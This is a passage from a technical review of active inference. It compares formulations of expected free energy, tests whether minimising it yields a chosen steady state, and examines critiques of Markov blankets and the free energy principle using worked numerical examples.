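Inside the logarithms, o and h are treated as independent, but the average is taken over their joint density. This subtracts I(h; o) from the joint divergence, just as G_plan subtracts it from G. The generalised functional also has a different kind of target, the product of an unbiased model of the world and a separate preference for certain observations.

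### Preferences over states or over observations

Authors also differ on whether an agent's preferences are over hidden states or observations. The 2020 paper treats the resulting versions of G_plan as mathematically equivalent. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) compared four published formulations and found that they form two pairs.

| Preferences | As risk plus ambiguity | Equivalent form |
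|---|---|---|
| over observations | KL(q(o) ‖ P(o)) + ambiguity | −⟨ln P(o)⟩ − I(h; o) |
| over hidden states | KL(q(h) ‖ P(h)) + ambiguity | ⟨ln q(h) − ln P(o, h)⟩ |

Ambiguity here is the average entropy of the observations given the hidden state. The comparison assumes that the target uses the same likelihood as the forecast, so the lower row is G_plan and exceeds the upper row by the conditional divergence. The upper row is the expected surprisal minus a non-negative quantity, so it can never exceed the expected surprisal. The lower row can be larger or smaller than the expected surprisal.

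Minimising the larger functional does not necessarily minimise the smaller one, although Champion and colleagues say it does. Take a building with two bright rooms and one dark room. An agent's preferences give probability 0.01 to the first bright room, 0.89 to the second and 0.10 to the dark room, so they give probability 0.90 to seeing a bright room. One policy leads to the first bright room and another to the dark room. With preferences over states, the bright-room policy scores 4.61 nats and the dark-room policy 2.30, so the agent goes to the dark room. With preferences over observations, the scores are 0.11 and 2.30, so it goes to the bright room.

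The shared likelihood also restricts which preferences over observations an agent can have. In the paper's example, each of two hidden states produces its own typical observation 60% of the time and the other observation 40% of the time. Any mixture of the states therefore produces the first observation between 40% and 60% of the time, so only preferences in that range fit the model. If the agent wants the first observation 80% of the time, solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

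Champion and colleagues trace the difficulty to notation. Papers often use P(o) for both the agent's preferences and the probability its model assigns to an observation, although the two generally differ. They conclude that a modeller must either choose compatible preferences or give up the mathematical links between the four formulations.

Champion and colleagues also looked for a derivation of each version from more basic assumptions. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston derives the version with preferences over states from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states. Champion and colleagues found no comparable justification for the version with preferences over observations, which is the one that separates into information gain and preferred outcomes.

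### Planning as variational inference

A more recent approach keeps variational free energy and changes the model. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, treat future observations, future states and the policy u as unknowns to infer together. They multiply the agent's predictive model p(o, h, u) by its preferences P(h) and by extra factors, which they call epistemic priors. Leaving aside unknown parameters of the model, there are two:

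- a factor for each policy, e raised to the entropy of q(h | u)
- a factor for each hidden state, e raised to minus the entropy of q(o | h)

Variational free energy contains minus the logarithm of the model. The first factor therefore contributes minus the entropy of the predicted states, which combines with the preferences to give risk. The second contributes ambiguity. Together they make up G_plan, and the result is

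F = average of G_plan over policies + KL(q(o, h, u) ‖ p(o, h, u))

If the agent is also learning the parameters of its model, a third factor adds a reward for observations that are informative about them.

The theorem is correct as an identity, but its result is built into the extra factors. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) acknowledge in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, a later paper with the same title, that they constructed the factors to produce this decomposition. The theorem shows that planning with G_plan can take the form of variational inference, but not that an agent that minimises variational free energy has to plan this way.

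The factors are also unusual as priors, because they depend on q, the density the agent is trying to find. The model therefore changes along with the agent's beliefs during the calculation, and the agent has to find a q that is consistent with the priors that q generates. Nuijten and colleagues report that standard gradient methods converged reliably in all their tests. But the usual proof that free energy bounds surprisal requires the model to stay fixed while q varies, so it does not apply to F as a whole.

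Unlike the forecast in the steady-state bound, q is also adjustable. The agent changes it to lower F, and it need not match what the predictive model implies. Suppose there is one policy, the model gives two future states equal odds, the agent prefers them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and observations reveal the state. F is 0.511 nats if q stays at even odds, but falls to its minimum of 0.223 nats when q gives the preferred state a probability of 0.75. The agent would then be planning as though the preferred state were three times as likely as the other, because the divergence term only partly constrains q to match the model. Nuijten and colleagues discuss this kind of optimism as a known problem in treating planning as inference.

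### What the simulations test

The 2025 paper had no simulations. Nuijten and colleagues ran three, in which they compared the full objective with two objectives that lack the epistemic priors. One is ordinary variational free energy with preferences. The other adds an entropy correction that Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed to counter optimistic planning.

In the first test, a reward was in one of the two arms of a T-shaped maze, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which arm. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and found the reward. The other two agents never visited the cue and chose the correct arm 48% and 52% of the time.

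In the second maze, actions could have random results, and a safe option gave a third of the full reward. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in every episode. An agent using sophisticated inference, which plans recursively over its own future beliefs, succeeded in 94%. An agent that used G_plan to score fixed sequences of actions succeeded in 61%. Scoring a fixed sequence leaves out the agent's ability to change course after seeing the cue, so it undervalues visiting the cue.

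In the third test, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door on a grid where it could see only nearby squares. The epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate, which was 89% with the full objective and with only the entropy correction. The plain objective succeeded in 4% of episodes. Nuijten and colleagues explain that in this task the agent comes across the information it needs while moving around, so it does not have to make a separate trip to find it.

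The mazes show that the extra terms can produce information-seeking behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that an agent needs those terms. In the T-maze, choosing an arm blindly earns an average reward of zero, because the penalty for a wrong choice equals the reward for a correct one. Visiting the cue first guarantees the full reward. An agent that maximised average reward and planned how to respond to each possible cue would therefore visit the cue first, without any separate reward for information. Millidge and colleagues suggested in 2020 that optimal exploration probably requires a model of several connected time steps and of the learning between them. With only a single step, there is no later decision for information to improve, so an agent will seek information only if its objective rewards it directly.

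### Planning without expected free energy

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* does not use G_plan. The paper models the agent's world as a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states follow one another at random and each produces an observation. Because future states and observations are also unknown, the paper treats them as it treats past hidden states. The agent then minimises a single KL divergence between its approximate beliefs and the model.

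For perception, this divergence equals variational free energy. For action, it differs from an expected free energy functional by an entropy term, although according to the paper, nobody in the active inference literature has used that functional.

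## Can minimising expected free energy produce a chosen steady state?

In the arguments so far, the dynamics determine the steady-state density p*. In the converse argument, a designer first chooses a density that describes what a system should do in the long run, then gives the system whatever behaviour minimises expected free energy. If this worked, the bound could be used to build self-organising systems as well as to describe them.

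Friston claimed in 2019 that "convergence to nonequilibrium steady-state is assured" if a particle's behaviour takes it to the autonomous state where expected free energy (EFE) is lowest. Millidge and colleagues wrote in their 2021 walkthrough that a designer "simply needs to define dynamics that minimize the EFE to achieve convergence", but added that the result might be a local minimum.

The chosen density then serves as the system's preferences. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, give the example of a body temperature around 37 °C, an innate preference that experience cannot revise. Designers can also turn rewards into preferences by making a state's probability grow exponentially with its reward. (The walkthrough's formula has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make better-rewarded states less probable.)

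### Where G is lowest

Suppose an engineer wants a greenhouse vent to be open 80% of the time and closed 20% of the time. If the vent's position is the only variable, G is its average steady-state surprisal. A controller that can freely set the probability of "open" faces these values, in nats:

| Probability of open | G | Entropy of the forecast | D (G minus entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
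| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

G keeps falling as the probability of "open" rises, so a controller that minimises G never closes the vent. It ends up 0.223 nats from the target, as far as a controller that tosses a coin. Only D, the full KL divergence, is lowest at 80%. So both claims are false if the controller can choose the forecast freely. The warning about local minima does not cover this case, because the global minimum of G is at 100% instead of 80%.

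Adding an environment does not help, because minimising G still favours the system's single most probable state. If several states are equally probable, minimising G does not select one of them. For example, the cell that feeds half the time in the long run could feed forever, and G would still be 0.693 nats, the same as at the steady state, as long as the water matched the cell's state 80% of the time.

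Friston's proof shows only that G(y) equals the predictive surprisal if the divergence is zero. The converse also holds, since the divergence must be zero if the two are equal on average. But minimising G does not guarantee that they are equal. When the vent is always open, G is as low as it can be and still exceeds the forecast's entropy by 0.223 nats. A designer who wants p* has to reduce that difference to zero.

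### Conditions that restore the claim

Since G is D plus the entropy of q_t(y), minimising G produces p* if p* is available and no available forecast has a lower entropy. Noise can prevent the entropy from going lower. For example, suppose the target p* is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a controller can shift the forecast's mean but noise keeps its variance at 1. All the available forecasts then have the same entropy, and G is lowest when the mean is 0, which gives the target. If the controller can also reduce the variance, G keeps falling as the forecast becomes narrower than the target.

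In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) make the same point about an agent's inputs. When the entropy of the inputs is constant, matching a target distribution and seeking the inputs most probable under it favour the same actions. The best available action may still fail to match the target. For example, if noise holds the variance at 2, a mean of 0 is best for both objectives, but the forecast remains wider than the target.

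A designer can also subtract the entropy explicitly. Minimising G − λ × (entropy of q_t(y)) makes the probability of each state y proportional to p*(y)^(1/λ). The vent is then open with probability 94% if λ is 0.5, 80% if λ is 1 and 67% if λ is 2. Only λ = 1 reproduces p*, and the functional is then D, which has the same form as the free energy of the expected future.

In a physical system, noise can replace the entropy term. If each copy of a system follows the flow Γ∇ln p* but the noise has strength Γ′ instead of Γ, the density settles to one proportional to p*^(Γ/Γ′). With matching noise this is p*, with half as much it is the narrower p*², and with none the copies collect at the peaks of p*. Without external states, G(y) is the steady-state surprisal, so a designer can produce p* by making each copy descend G(y) and adding noise of matching strength. This is the sound version of the recipe,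 but it is the flow formula with Q set to zero, and D is the quantity guaranteed to fall as the density approaches p*.

### Choosing policies at random

An agent with discrete states usually cannot set a probability directly. It chooses a policy u, which leads to a final state h, which produces an outcome o. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, the agent chooses its policy at random, and the question is which distributions q(u) would make the final states match a target P(h). The answer in Appendix B is the steady-state lemma given earlier: the average Gibbs energy (risk plus β times ambiguity) equals the average surprisal of the policies plus KL(q(h) ‖ P(h)).

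The proof is short. Since β is the uncertainty about the policy divided by the uncertainty about the outcome, both given the final state, multiplying the average ambiguity by β turns it into uncertainty about the policy. The average Gibbs energy is therefore

⟨ln q(h | u) − ln P(h) − ln q(u | h)⟩

By Bayes' rule, ln q(h | u) − ln q(u | h) equals ln q(h) − ln q(u). Substituting this gives the identity. The lemma assumes that policies affect outcomes only through the final state and that β is well defined. It doesn't use any dynamics.

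Da Costa and colleagues then say that an agent will reach a steady state if it chooses policies by a softmax, with probability proportional to e^(−Gibbs energy). This does not follow. Let Z be the sum of e^(−Gibbs energy) over all policies. The surprisal of each policy under the softmax is its Gibbs energy plus ln Z, so the lemma gives

KL(q(h) ‖ P(h)) = −ln Z

The final states match the target only if Z is 1. Suppose an agent prefers three final states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but has only two policies, one that always leads to the first state and one that always leads to the second. Each reachable state comes from only one policy, so β is 0 as long as outcomes are noisy. Z is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the softmax gives the two reachable states probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The divergence from the target is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats. No other weighting of the two policies would make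 it smaller, but the "steady state" is no longer the density that the designer chose.

An agent also cannot simply set β, because β depends on q(u). When β is 1, Gibbs energy is the planning functional G_plan, but by the lemma β is 1 only if the uncertainty about the policy equals the uncertainty about the outcome. Da Costa and colleagues justify this case by citing the earlier claim that the most likely paths of such systems minimise expected free energy. That claim rests on an approximation that is poor before the system reaches its steady state.

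Ordinary planning agents use G_plan whether or not the two uncertainties agree. Suppose the command "open" leaves the vent open 90% of the time, while "close" leaves it open 30% of the time. The agent can see the vent, so there is no ambiguity, and G_plan equals the risk, which is 0.037 nats for "open" and 0.583 for "close". If the agent uses a softmax, it chooses "open" with probability 0.63, and the vent is open 68% of the time. Choosing "open" with probability 5/6 would have met the 80% target exactly. Always choosing the command with the lower score would have left the vent open 90% of the time.

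Conversely, Corollary 3 in the same appendix states that a system that has reached a general steady state will "appear to behave in a Bayes optimal fashion", both in seeking information and in pursuing its preferences. A designer cannot use this, because it assumes the steady state that the designer wants to bring about. The corollary is also stronger than the lemma allows, since the lemma concerns averages. In the earlier example of policies A and B, the final states matched the target when A had probability 0.2, but a softmax of the same Gibbs energies would give A a probability of 0.34.

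### Does a bound on risk help?

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues take another route in the appendix to *Sophisticated Inference*. They define a generalised free energy, which differs from the earlier functional of that name:

F_gen = ⟨ln q(h, u) − ln P(o, h)⟩

F_gen is the average of G_plan over policies minus the entropy of q(u). Their Bayes-optimality lemma states that F_gen is at least KL(q(o) ‖ P(o)), the risk over outcomes. They assume a prior over policies, P(u), whose logarithm is minus the policy's ambiguity, so the agent favours policies that lead to informative states. F_gen is then the average risk over states plus KL(q(u) ‖ P(u)). Risk over states is never smaller than risk over outcomes, so the bound follows if KL(q(u) ‖ P(u)) cannot be negative.

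That term can be negative if the prior's probabilities sum to more than 1, as they do when an agent has several policies and no ambiguity. If two interchangeable policies each produce exactly the target, the risk is zero, but choosing between them with even odds gives an F_gen of −0.693 nats, which is below the risk. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities sum to 1 adds a constant to F_gen and restores the bound if each policy's ambiguity is fixed.

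The appendix then concludes that minimising the bound makes outcomes independent of policies, and hence of initial conditions. But minimising a sum need not bring each term to zero. If the vent has two fully reliable commands, each with a prior of 0.5, the repaired F_gen reaches its minimum of 0.693 nats when the agent chooses "open" 80% of the time. Of this, 0.193 nats is the divergence of q(u) from the prior, and 0.500 nats is the mutual information between command and outcome. The vent's position matches the target distribution, but the command still determines it completely. The result does not depend on where the vent started, but only because reliable commands can reach the target from either position.

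A rearrangement of F_gen shows why the same objective failed with unreliable commands:

F_gen = KL(q(h) ‖ P(h)) + uncertainty about o given h − uncertainty about u given h

When β is 1, the uncertainties cancel and F_gen equals the divergence from the target. But minimising F_gen doesn't keep the uncertainties equal, because an agent can also lower F_gen by making its policy harder to infer from the final state. With the unreliable commands, the softmax has an F_gen of −0.420 but diverges from the target by 0.040 nats. The mixture that matches the target has a higher F_gen, −0.323.

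The appendix's second lemma, the steady-state result described earlier, is correct, but it assumes that every policy's surprisal equals its Gibbs energy, which implies Z = 1. The appendix obtains this equality for β = 1 by minimising F_gen, but that minimisation gives a surprisal of G_plan plus ln Z.

A later corollary is closer to a valid converse. Average G_plan is the average risk plus the average ambiguity, and for discrete states neither can be negative. So if average G_plan is close to zero, the final states must be close to the target. Minimising average G_plan does not guarantee this, because the minimum may be well above zero. The vent's reliable commands score 0.223 and 1.609 nats, so no mixture of them has an average near zero, not even the one that matches the target.

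| Result | Assumed | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state lemma, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* | policies act on outcomes only through final states; β is the ratio of uncertainties | average Gibbs energy equals average policy surprisal exactly when final states match the target |
| Corollary 3, same appendix | the system has reached a general steady state | its behaviour looks optimal |
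| Bayes-optimality lemma, *Sophisticated Inference* | a prior that favours unambiguous policies and sums to at most 1 | F_gen is at least the risk over outcomes |
| Steady-state lemma, *Sophisticated Inference* | each policy's surprisal equals its Gibbs energy | final states match the target and do not depend on initial observations |

### Matching a target or seeking its peak

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides objectives into evidence objectives, which maximise the average log probability of future observations under the target, and divergence objectives, which minimise the KL divergence between expected and desired observations. The two differ by the entropy of the expected observations, just as G and D do in the vent example.

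They illustrated this with a target made of two bell curves, with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4. They fitted a predicted density of the same type to each objective. The density collapsed to an extremely sharp peak at the target's mode under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective. The two objectives agree if the target has a single sharp peak.

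Hafner and colleagues apply this contrast to active inference. They subtract the entropy of the inputs from expected free energy to get a joint KL divergence, and conclude that an active inference agent with nothing left to learn would settle on the single most probable input. But the expected free energy in their equation uses the agent's beliefs after the input arrives, so it is G, not G_plan.

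G_plan includes a divergence over hidden states, so it can favour a spread of states. If a single policy could produce any distribution over final states, G_plan would be lowest when q(h) is proportional to P(h)e^(−ambiguity of h). This distribution equals the target P(h) if all states are equally ambiguous, but otherwise it gives ambiguous states less probability than the target does. For example, if a sensor reports the vent's position correctly when it is closed and at random when it is open, "open" has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats, and the distribution that minimises G_plan has the vent open only 67% of the time, which is less than the target.

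KL control, the case β = 0, scores policies by risk alone, but even this does not guarantee a match to the target. With the reliable commands, a planner that always picks the lowest-risk policy always keeps the vent open, because each policy produces a single state and "open" is closer to the target. To match the target, the planner must apply the divergence to the whole mixture of policies or choose between them at random with suitable probabilities.

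Whether matching is desirable depends on what the target's spread means. If the target is a schedule that keeps a vent open 80% of the time, a vent that never closes has failed. But a target for body temperature may be spread out only because small deviations are tolerable, in which case a controller that holds the temperature at exactly 37 °C is doing well. The same issue arises when probabilities encode rewards. With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the average log preference is 0.277 nats lower under matching than under always choosing the better state.

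Millidge and colleagues suggest that divergence objectives could explain probability matching. In experiments where one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. They win 82% of the time, although always choosing the first would win 90%. Whether minimising a divergence reproduces this behaviour depends on which preferences the modeller assumes. It does if the target assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the choices themselves. If the target is to win 90% of the time, the only way to match it is to choose the better option every time.

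### Specifying the preferences

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify a preference distribution. They compare four agents in a grid-world navigation task, with hard or soft goals and with or without intermediate goals. If a hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one location, seeking the peak and matching the density amount to the same thing, but the difference matters for soft goals.

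A steady state also has to last, but the steady-state lemma concerns only one future time. Da Costa and colleagues extend the lemma by summing Gibbs energies over several times, and equality then requires a match at each time. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) uses preferences with a separate factor for each time step. Using the same factor at every step is a natural way to specify a density that persists.

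Such preferences still don't determine the kind of steady state, because the same density can exist with or without circulation, as with the token on the circle. A designer who wants circulation must specify preferences over transitions or build in the circulating flow.

When planning is formulated as variational inference, the objective also includes the divergence of the agent's beliefs from its predictive model. The same term appears in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which sums average G_plan over time steps. Nuijten and colleagues describe the divergence as a penalty for changing beliefs. Minimising the whole objective generally produces a compromise between what the agent prefers and what its model predicts, so even a successful optimisation does not generally yield the preferred density.

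*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) replaces the epistemic priors, which depend on q, with explicit entropy corrections to the objective. This makes it easier to see which entropies an agent is rewarding, but q is still the agent's belief. Hafner and colleagues' framework instead moves the actual distribution of inputs and internal variables towards the target. An agent can bring its beliefs into line with its preferences without changing the world, so a match between q and the target shows that the system has reached the chosen density only if q predicts the system accurately.

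## Which systems meet the conditions, and is a steady state needed?

The inequality holds for any two densities over the same states, so every system satisfies it. The claims researchers build on it require much more. In an appendix to their walkthrough, Millidge and colleagues list more than twenty assumptions behind the free energy principle, from Gaussian noise to a smooth map between the inside and the outside of a system. The bound does not require most of these assumptions.

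### What each claim needs

| Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| G is at least the expected surprisal | two densities over the same states (for G to be finite, p* must allow everything the forecast allows) |
| The joint divergence D never rises | fixed dynamics without memory, and a density p* that they leave unchanged |
| In the long run, G equals the entropy of q_t(y) | the system and its environment converge together to a single p* |
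| Apart from circulation, autonomous states flow towards lower steady-state surprisal | the flow formula, no direct influence of external states on autonomous ones, and no circulating flow between autonomous and sensory states |
| Internal states appear to infer external ones | all of the above, a Markov blanket, and a map from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state |

D falls even if the noise is not Gaussian. When two densities pass through the same random transition, they cannot become easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between them cannot grow. This holds both for systems that jump between states, such as the cell that feeds or lies dormant, and for systems that follow a Langevin equation.

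Convergence is a stronger condition because the environment must converge too. Millidge and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the idea of an organism that stays steady in a changing world. A person's body maintains homeostasis during a walk or a flight to a conference, even though the surroundings are far from a steady state.

Suppose the cell has reached its long-run odds of feeding half the time, but somebody has just replaced the water, so the nutrient level is not yet related to the cell's state. All four combinations of cell and water then have a forecast probability of 0.25. D is 0.223 nats, and G is 0.916 nats, well above the entropy of 0.693, even though the cell would appear settled to an observer who watched only the cell.

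Millidge and colleagues suggest counting only a small bubble around the organism as its environment and treating the rest of the universe as noise acting on it. Then only the bubble has to reach a steady state. This requires influences from outside the bubble to behave like memoryless noise, and slow influences such as the seasons do not.

### Does a boundary make a Markov blanket?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that physical separation, in which the outside affects the inside only through a boundary, does not imply the statistical separation of a Markov blanket, or vice versa. Informal accounts often assume that physical separation guarantees a Markov blanket.

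Their counterexamples are linear Ornstein-Uhlenbeck systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. In one of them, each variable returns to zero at a rate of 1, and every influence that the principle permits has a strength of −2/3. The external and internal variables do not act on each other directly, yet at the steady state they have a correlation of 0.15 conditional on the sensory and active variables, or 0.012 nats of conditional mutual information.

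The correlation arises because the internal variable retains the effects of recent sensory states. The environment's state at that time is related to its present state, but the sensory variable has since changed. Millidge and colleagues credit Biehl with pointing out the awkward consequence that a strict blanket seems to prevent a system's interior from accumulating any information about the environment that is not also present in its surface.

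This system still converges to a unique steady state. Although it has no Markov blanket, D falls to zero and G comes to equal the entropy of the system's states. The counterexample therefore affects the inference interpretation but not the bound.

Biehl and colleagues found an example of the opposite case, a system whose inside and outside act on each other directly but are independent given the blanket. The direct coupling has to be finely tuned to about −0.08, where it exactly cancels the other contributions.

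One published way to guarantee a Markov blanket is to rule out circulating flow between the blanket and the states on either side of it. Biehl and colleagues showed that, together with the usual limits on which states influence which, this prevents sensory states from acting directly on internal states and active states from acting directly on external ones. The four groups of states then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still good names for the two middle groups.

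They also disproved the original free energy lemma, in which Friston claimed in 2013 that the internal states themselves encode a density over external states, and that the system's flow descends the resulting free energy. Biehl and colleagues found systems for which no such density exists. Later versions use the most likely internal state given the blanket instead of the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, to which their proofs do not apply, but they object that the most likely internal state is by definition a function of the blanket. It is therefore unclear why one should attribute beliefs about the world to the internal states rather than to the blanket.

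### Weakly coupled systems

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* examines how common blankets are, which a few counterexamples do not show. It considers linear systems whose variables influence one another only weakly, so that every quantity can be written as a series in the coupling strength.

To first order, these systems always have a Markov blanket. To second order, the dependence between inside and outside, given the blanket, is proportional to

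C_es C_is + C_ea C_ia

where C_es is the strength with which the sensory state acts on the external state, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. The sum vanishes if the influences run one way round a circle, if the boundary has two layers, or if the two products happen to cancel. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that exact blankets occupy only a narrow range of parameters.

How much this failure matters depends on its size. If every permitted coupling is 0.1, the remaining correlation between inside and outside is only about 0.005. Weak couplings therefore easily produce an approximate blanket.

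The limits on circulating flow are much harder to meet. With Γ = 1, the circulating coupling between two variables is, to first order, half the difference between their influences on each other. If an active state acts on the environment with a strength of 0.1 and the environment does not act back, the circulating coupling between them is 0.05, ten times the error in the blanket. Removing all such couplings requires every interaction between groups to be symmetric. Since the environment may not act directly on the active states, the active states then could not act directly on the environment either. Aguilera and colleagues argue that organisms depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, for instance to keep their insides different from their outsides.

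The map between internal and external states was the easiest condition to meet. In a linear system, the most likely internal state and the most likely external state are both linear functions of the blanket state, so one can usually compute either from the other. Aguilera and colleagues note that this holds whether or not the blanket makes internal and external states independent.

Even with the map in place, the average flow of the external states still differs from the movement of the most likely external state. Take an external variable e and a blanket variable b that each return to zero at a rate of 1 and act on each other with a strength of 0.1. When b = 1, the most likely value of e is 0.1. At that value, the pull of b on e balances the return of e to zero, so the average flow of e given b is zero. But b is falling at an average rate of 0.99, so the most likely value of e is falling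 at a rate of 0.099. Aguilera and colleagues found this mismatch in exactly those weakly coupled systems that satisfy the limits on circulating flow.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. They call the analysis rigorous but argue that it misinterprets surprisal and variational free energy, especially their slopes and minima. This dispute does not affect the two-variable example, which follows from the equations of motion alone.

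### A narrower principle

Friston and colleagues reply to Biehl in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They agree that sparse coupling and a Markov blanket are separate conditions, say that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and concede that early papers did not make this explicit. They also specify a class of systems that satisfy both, in which circulating flow can link external states to sensory states and internal states to active states, but cannot link autonomous states to sensory or external states. Their examples are an eardrum that vibrates with the air and a neural circuit that generates the rhythm of breathing.

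This is less strict than banning all circulation between groups, because active states can now act directly on the environment, though only weakly. In the linear case, the strength of that action equals the circulating coupling between external and sensory states times the sensory-active entry of the inverse covariance matrix. If the other couplings are at most 0.1, each factor is at most about 0.1, so the direct effect of action on the environment is at most about 0.01. With one variable of each kind and equal noise, the sensory and active states must also act on each other with equal strength. The objection about asymmetry therefore still largely applies.

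Friston and colleagues give a mercury thermometer as an example of a system that meets the conditions. The surrounding temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the volume of the mercury is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Once you know the volume, knowing the surrounding temperature doesn't help you infer the height. The example also supports Biehl's worry about where the beliefs are, since you can't learn anything about the surroundings from the height that you couldn't learn from the bulb temperature and the volume.

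A bolder reply is that blankets are typical of complex systems, and that linear systems are a misleading test. In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021) conjecture that in sufficiently high-dimensional and nonlinear systems, two states are independent given all the others whenever one does not influence the other. They write the influence of one state on another as a sum of terms. If the influence is zero, either every term is zero, which makes the two states conditionally independent, or the terms cancel. Terms can cancel at every point only if their forms match exactly, which they expect to be extremely rare. They acknowledge that cancellation predominates in linear systems.

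One paper tested the idea on two Lorenz systems, each with three variables, coupled only through their first variables. Those two variables formed a Markov blanket between the remaining pairs. But the calculation used an approximation whose steady state is a bell-shaped density by construction. The paper notes that the approximate flow is not the Lorenz flow, so the blanket belongs to the approximate system.

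The argument from rarity is also weaker than it looks. The same flow determines all the terms, and they must add up to zero wherever the influence is absent, so they are not independent functions that would have to match by luck. Nonlinearity alone does not remove the problem either. Adding a very weak restoring force, proportional to the cube of each variable, to the four-variable counterexample makes the system nonlinear but hardly changes its steady state, so the correlation of about 0.15 remains. Placing a thousand independent copies side by side gives a system of 4,000 dimensions with the same correlation in every copy. The conjecture can therefore hold only for systems that are nonlinear enough, and it does not yet specify how nonlinear they must be.

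### Organisms that grow, age and die

Millidge and colleagues raise the extreme but illustrative objection that no organism maintains a steady state forever, since every organism ages and dies, and even the universe as a whole will probably decay to equilibrium eventually. They reply that the free energy principle is best understood as a local theory, which can hold approximately for a limited time, much as linear approximations do elsewhere in physics. They add that someone still has to show that its assumptions hold locally, and that nobody knows how well its conclusions still hold when those assumptions are slightly violated.

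Without some such restriction, p* is useless as a description of life. If dead cells stay dead, a mortal cell's only steady state is death. Every living state then has infinite steady-state surprisal, and G is infinite as long as the forecast probability that the cell is alive is above zero, so the inequality holds only trivially.

A better choice for p* is the long-run density among survivors. Suppose a cell switches between feeding and dormancy at a rate of once per hour in each direction, and dies at a rate of 0.001 per hour in either state. Among surviving cells, the probability of feeding changes exactly as it would if cells never died. Three hours after an observer sees the cell feeding, the forecast is within 0.00001 nats of even odds. The cell's expected lifetime is 1,000 hours, so the bound is practically exact for nearly all of its life. If dormant cells died faster than feeding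 ones, the density among survivors would still become steady, with somewhat different odds, but the proof that D never rises would no longer apply.

Growth and ageing are different because they change the steady state itself. Let a variable x return at a rate of 1 to a set point that moves at a constant speed v, with Γ = 1. At any moment, the steady state that the current dynamics would produce is a bell curve of variance 1 centred on the set point. The forecast settles into the same shape but trails the set point by a distance v, so its divergence from the momentary steady state levels off at v²/2 instead of falling to zero.

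| Speed of the set point | Lag | Lasting divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For this system, "approximately" means that the set point moves much less than one standard deviation in the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance. The local reading works if this holds. Over a week, body temperature would probably meet this condition, but an embryo's shape would not. The example also shows why D needs a fixed p*. If the set point starts to move after the system has settled, the divergence rises from zero to v²/2.

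Some systems do not last long enough to converge. Suppose the cell starts out feeding, switches between feeding and dormancy at a rate of 0.001 per hour in each direction, and lives for exactly 100 hours. When it dies, the forecast probability of feeding is still 0.91. Ignoring the water, G is 0.693 nats throughout, because both states are equally likely under p*. The entropy of the forecast, however, has risen only from zero to 0.304 nats.

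Both inequalities hold throughout this cell's life, and D falls from 0.693 to 0.389 nats. But the equality would hold only after the cell has ceased to exist. It correctly describes where the dynamics would lead if they had enough time. The even odds in p* are also a poor guide to how the cell lives, since on average it spends 95% of its life feeding. It would be odd to call p* the cell's preferred way of life, and any other reference density would have given an equally valid bound.

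### Probabilities of paths

A later formulation avoids these difficulties by assigning probabilities to whole paths instead of using a steady-state density. *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes three ways of applying the principle. In one of them, "path-tracking", the trajectories of internal states encode beliefs about the trajectories of external states.

The Langevin equation gives the probabilities directly. Over a short time step Δt, the change in x is Gaussian, with mean f(x)Δt and variance 2ΓΔt. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of a path from a known start. The calculation works just as well for a growing embryo or a particle that diffuses in open space and never reaches a steady state.

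Let E, S and A be the paths of the external, sensory and autonomous states over some period, with all probabilities conditional on the system's initial particular state. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, the expected free energy of an autonomous path has the form

G_path(A) = average under p(E, S | A) of ln p(E | A) − ln p(E, S, A)

This resembles the planning functional G_plan more than G, because the first density describes the environment before accounting for the sensory path. It therefore splits into risk and ambiguity, as G_plan does. Risk is the divergence between the external paths expected given A and those expected from the initial state alone. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the system's own path given the external path. The density of external paths from the initial state serves as the agent's preferences, in place of p*.

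By the product rule, the surprisal of an autonomous path can be written in a similar form:

−ln p(A) = average under p(E, S | A) of ln p(E, S | A) − ln p(E, S, A)

Subtracting one expression from the other leaves

G_path(A) = −ln p(A) + entropy of S given E and A

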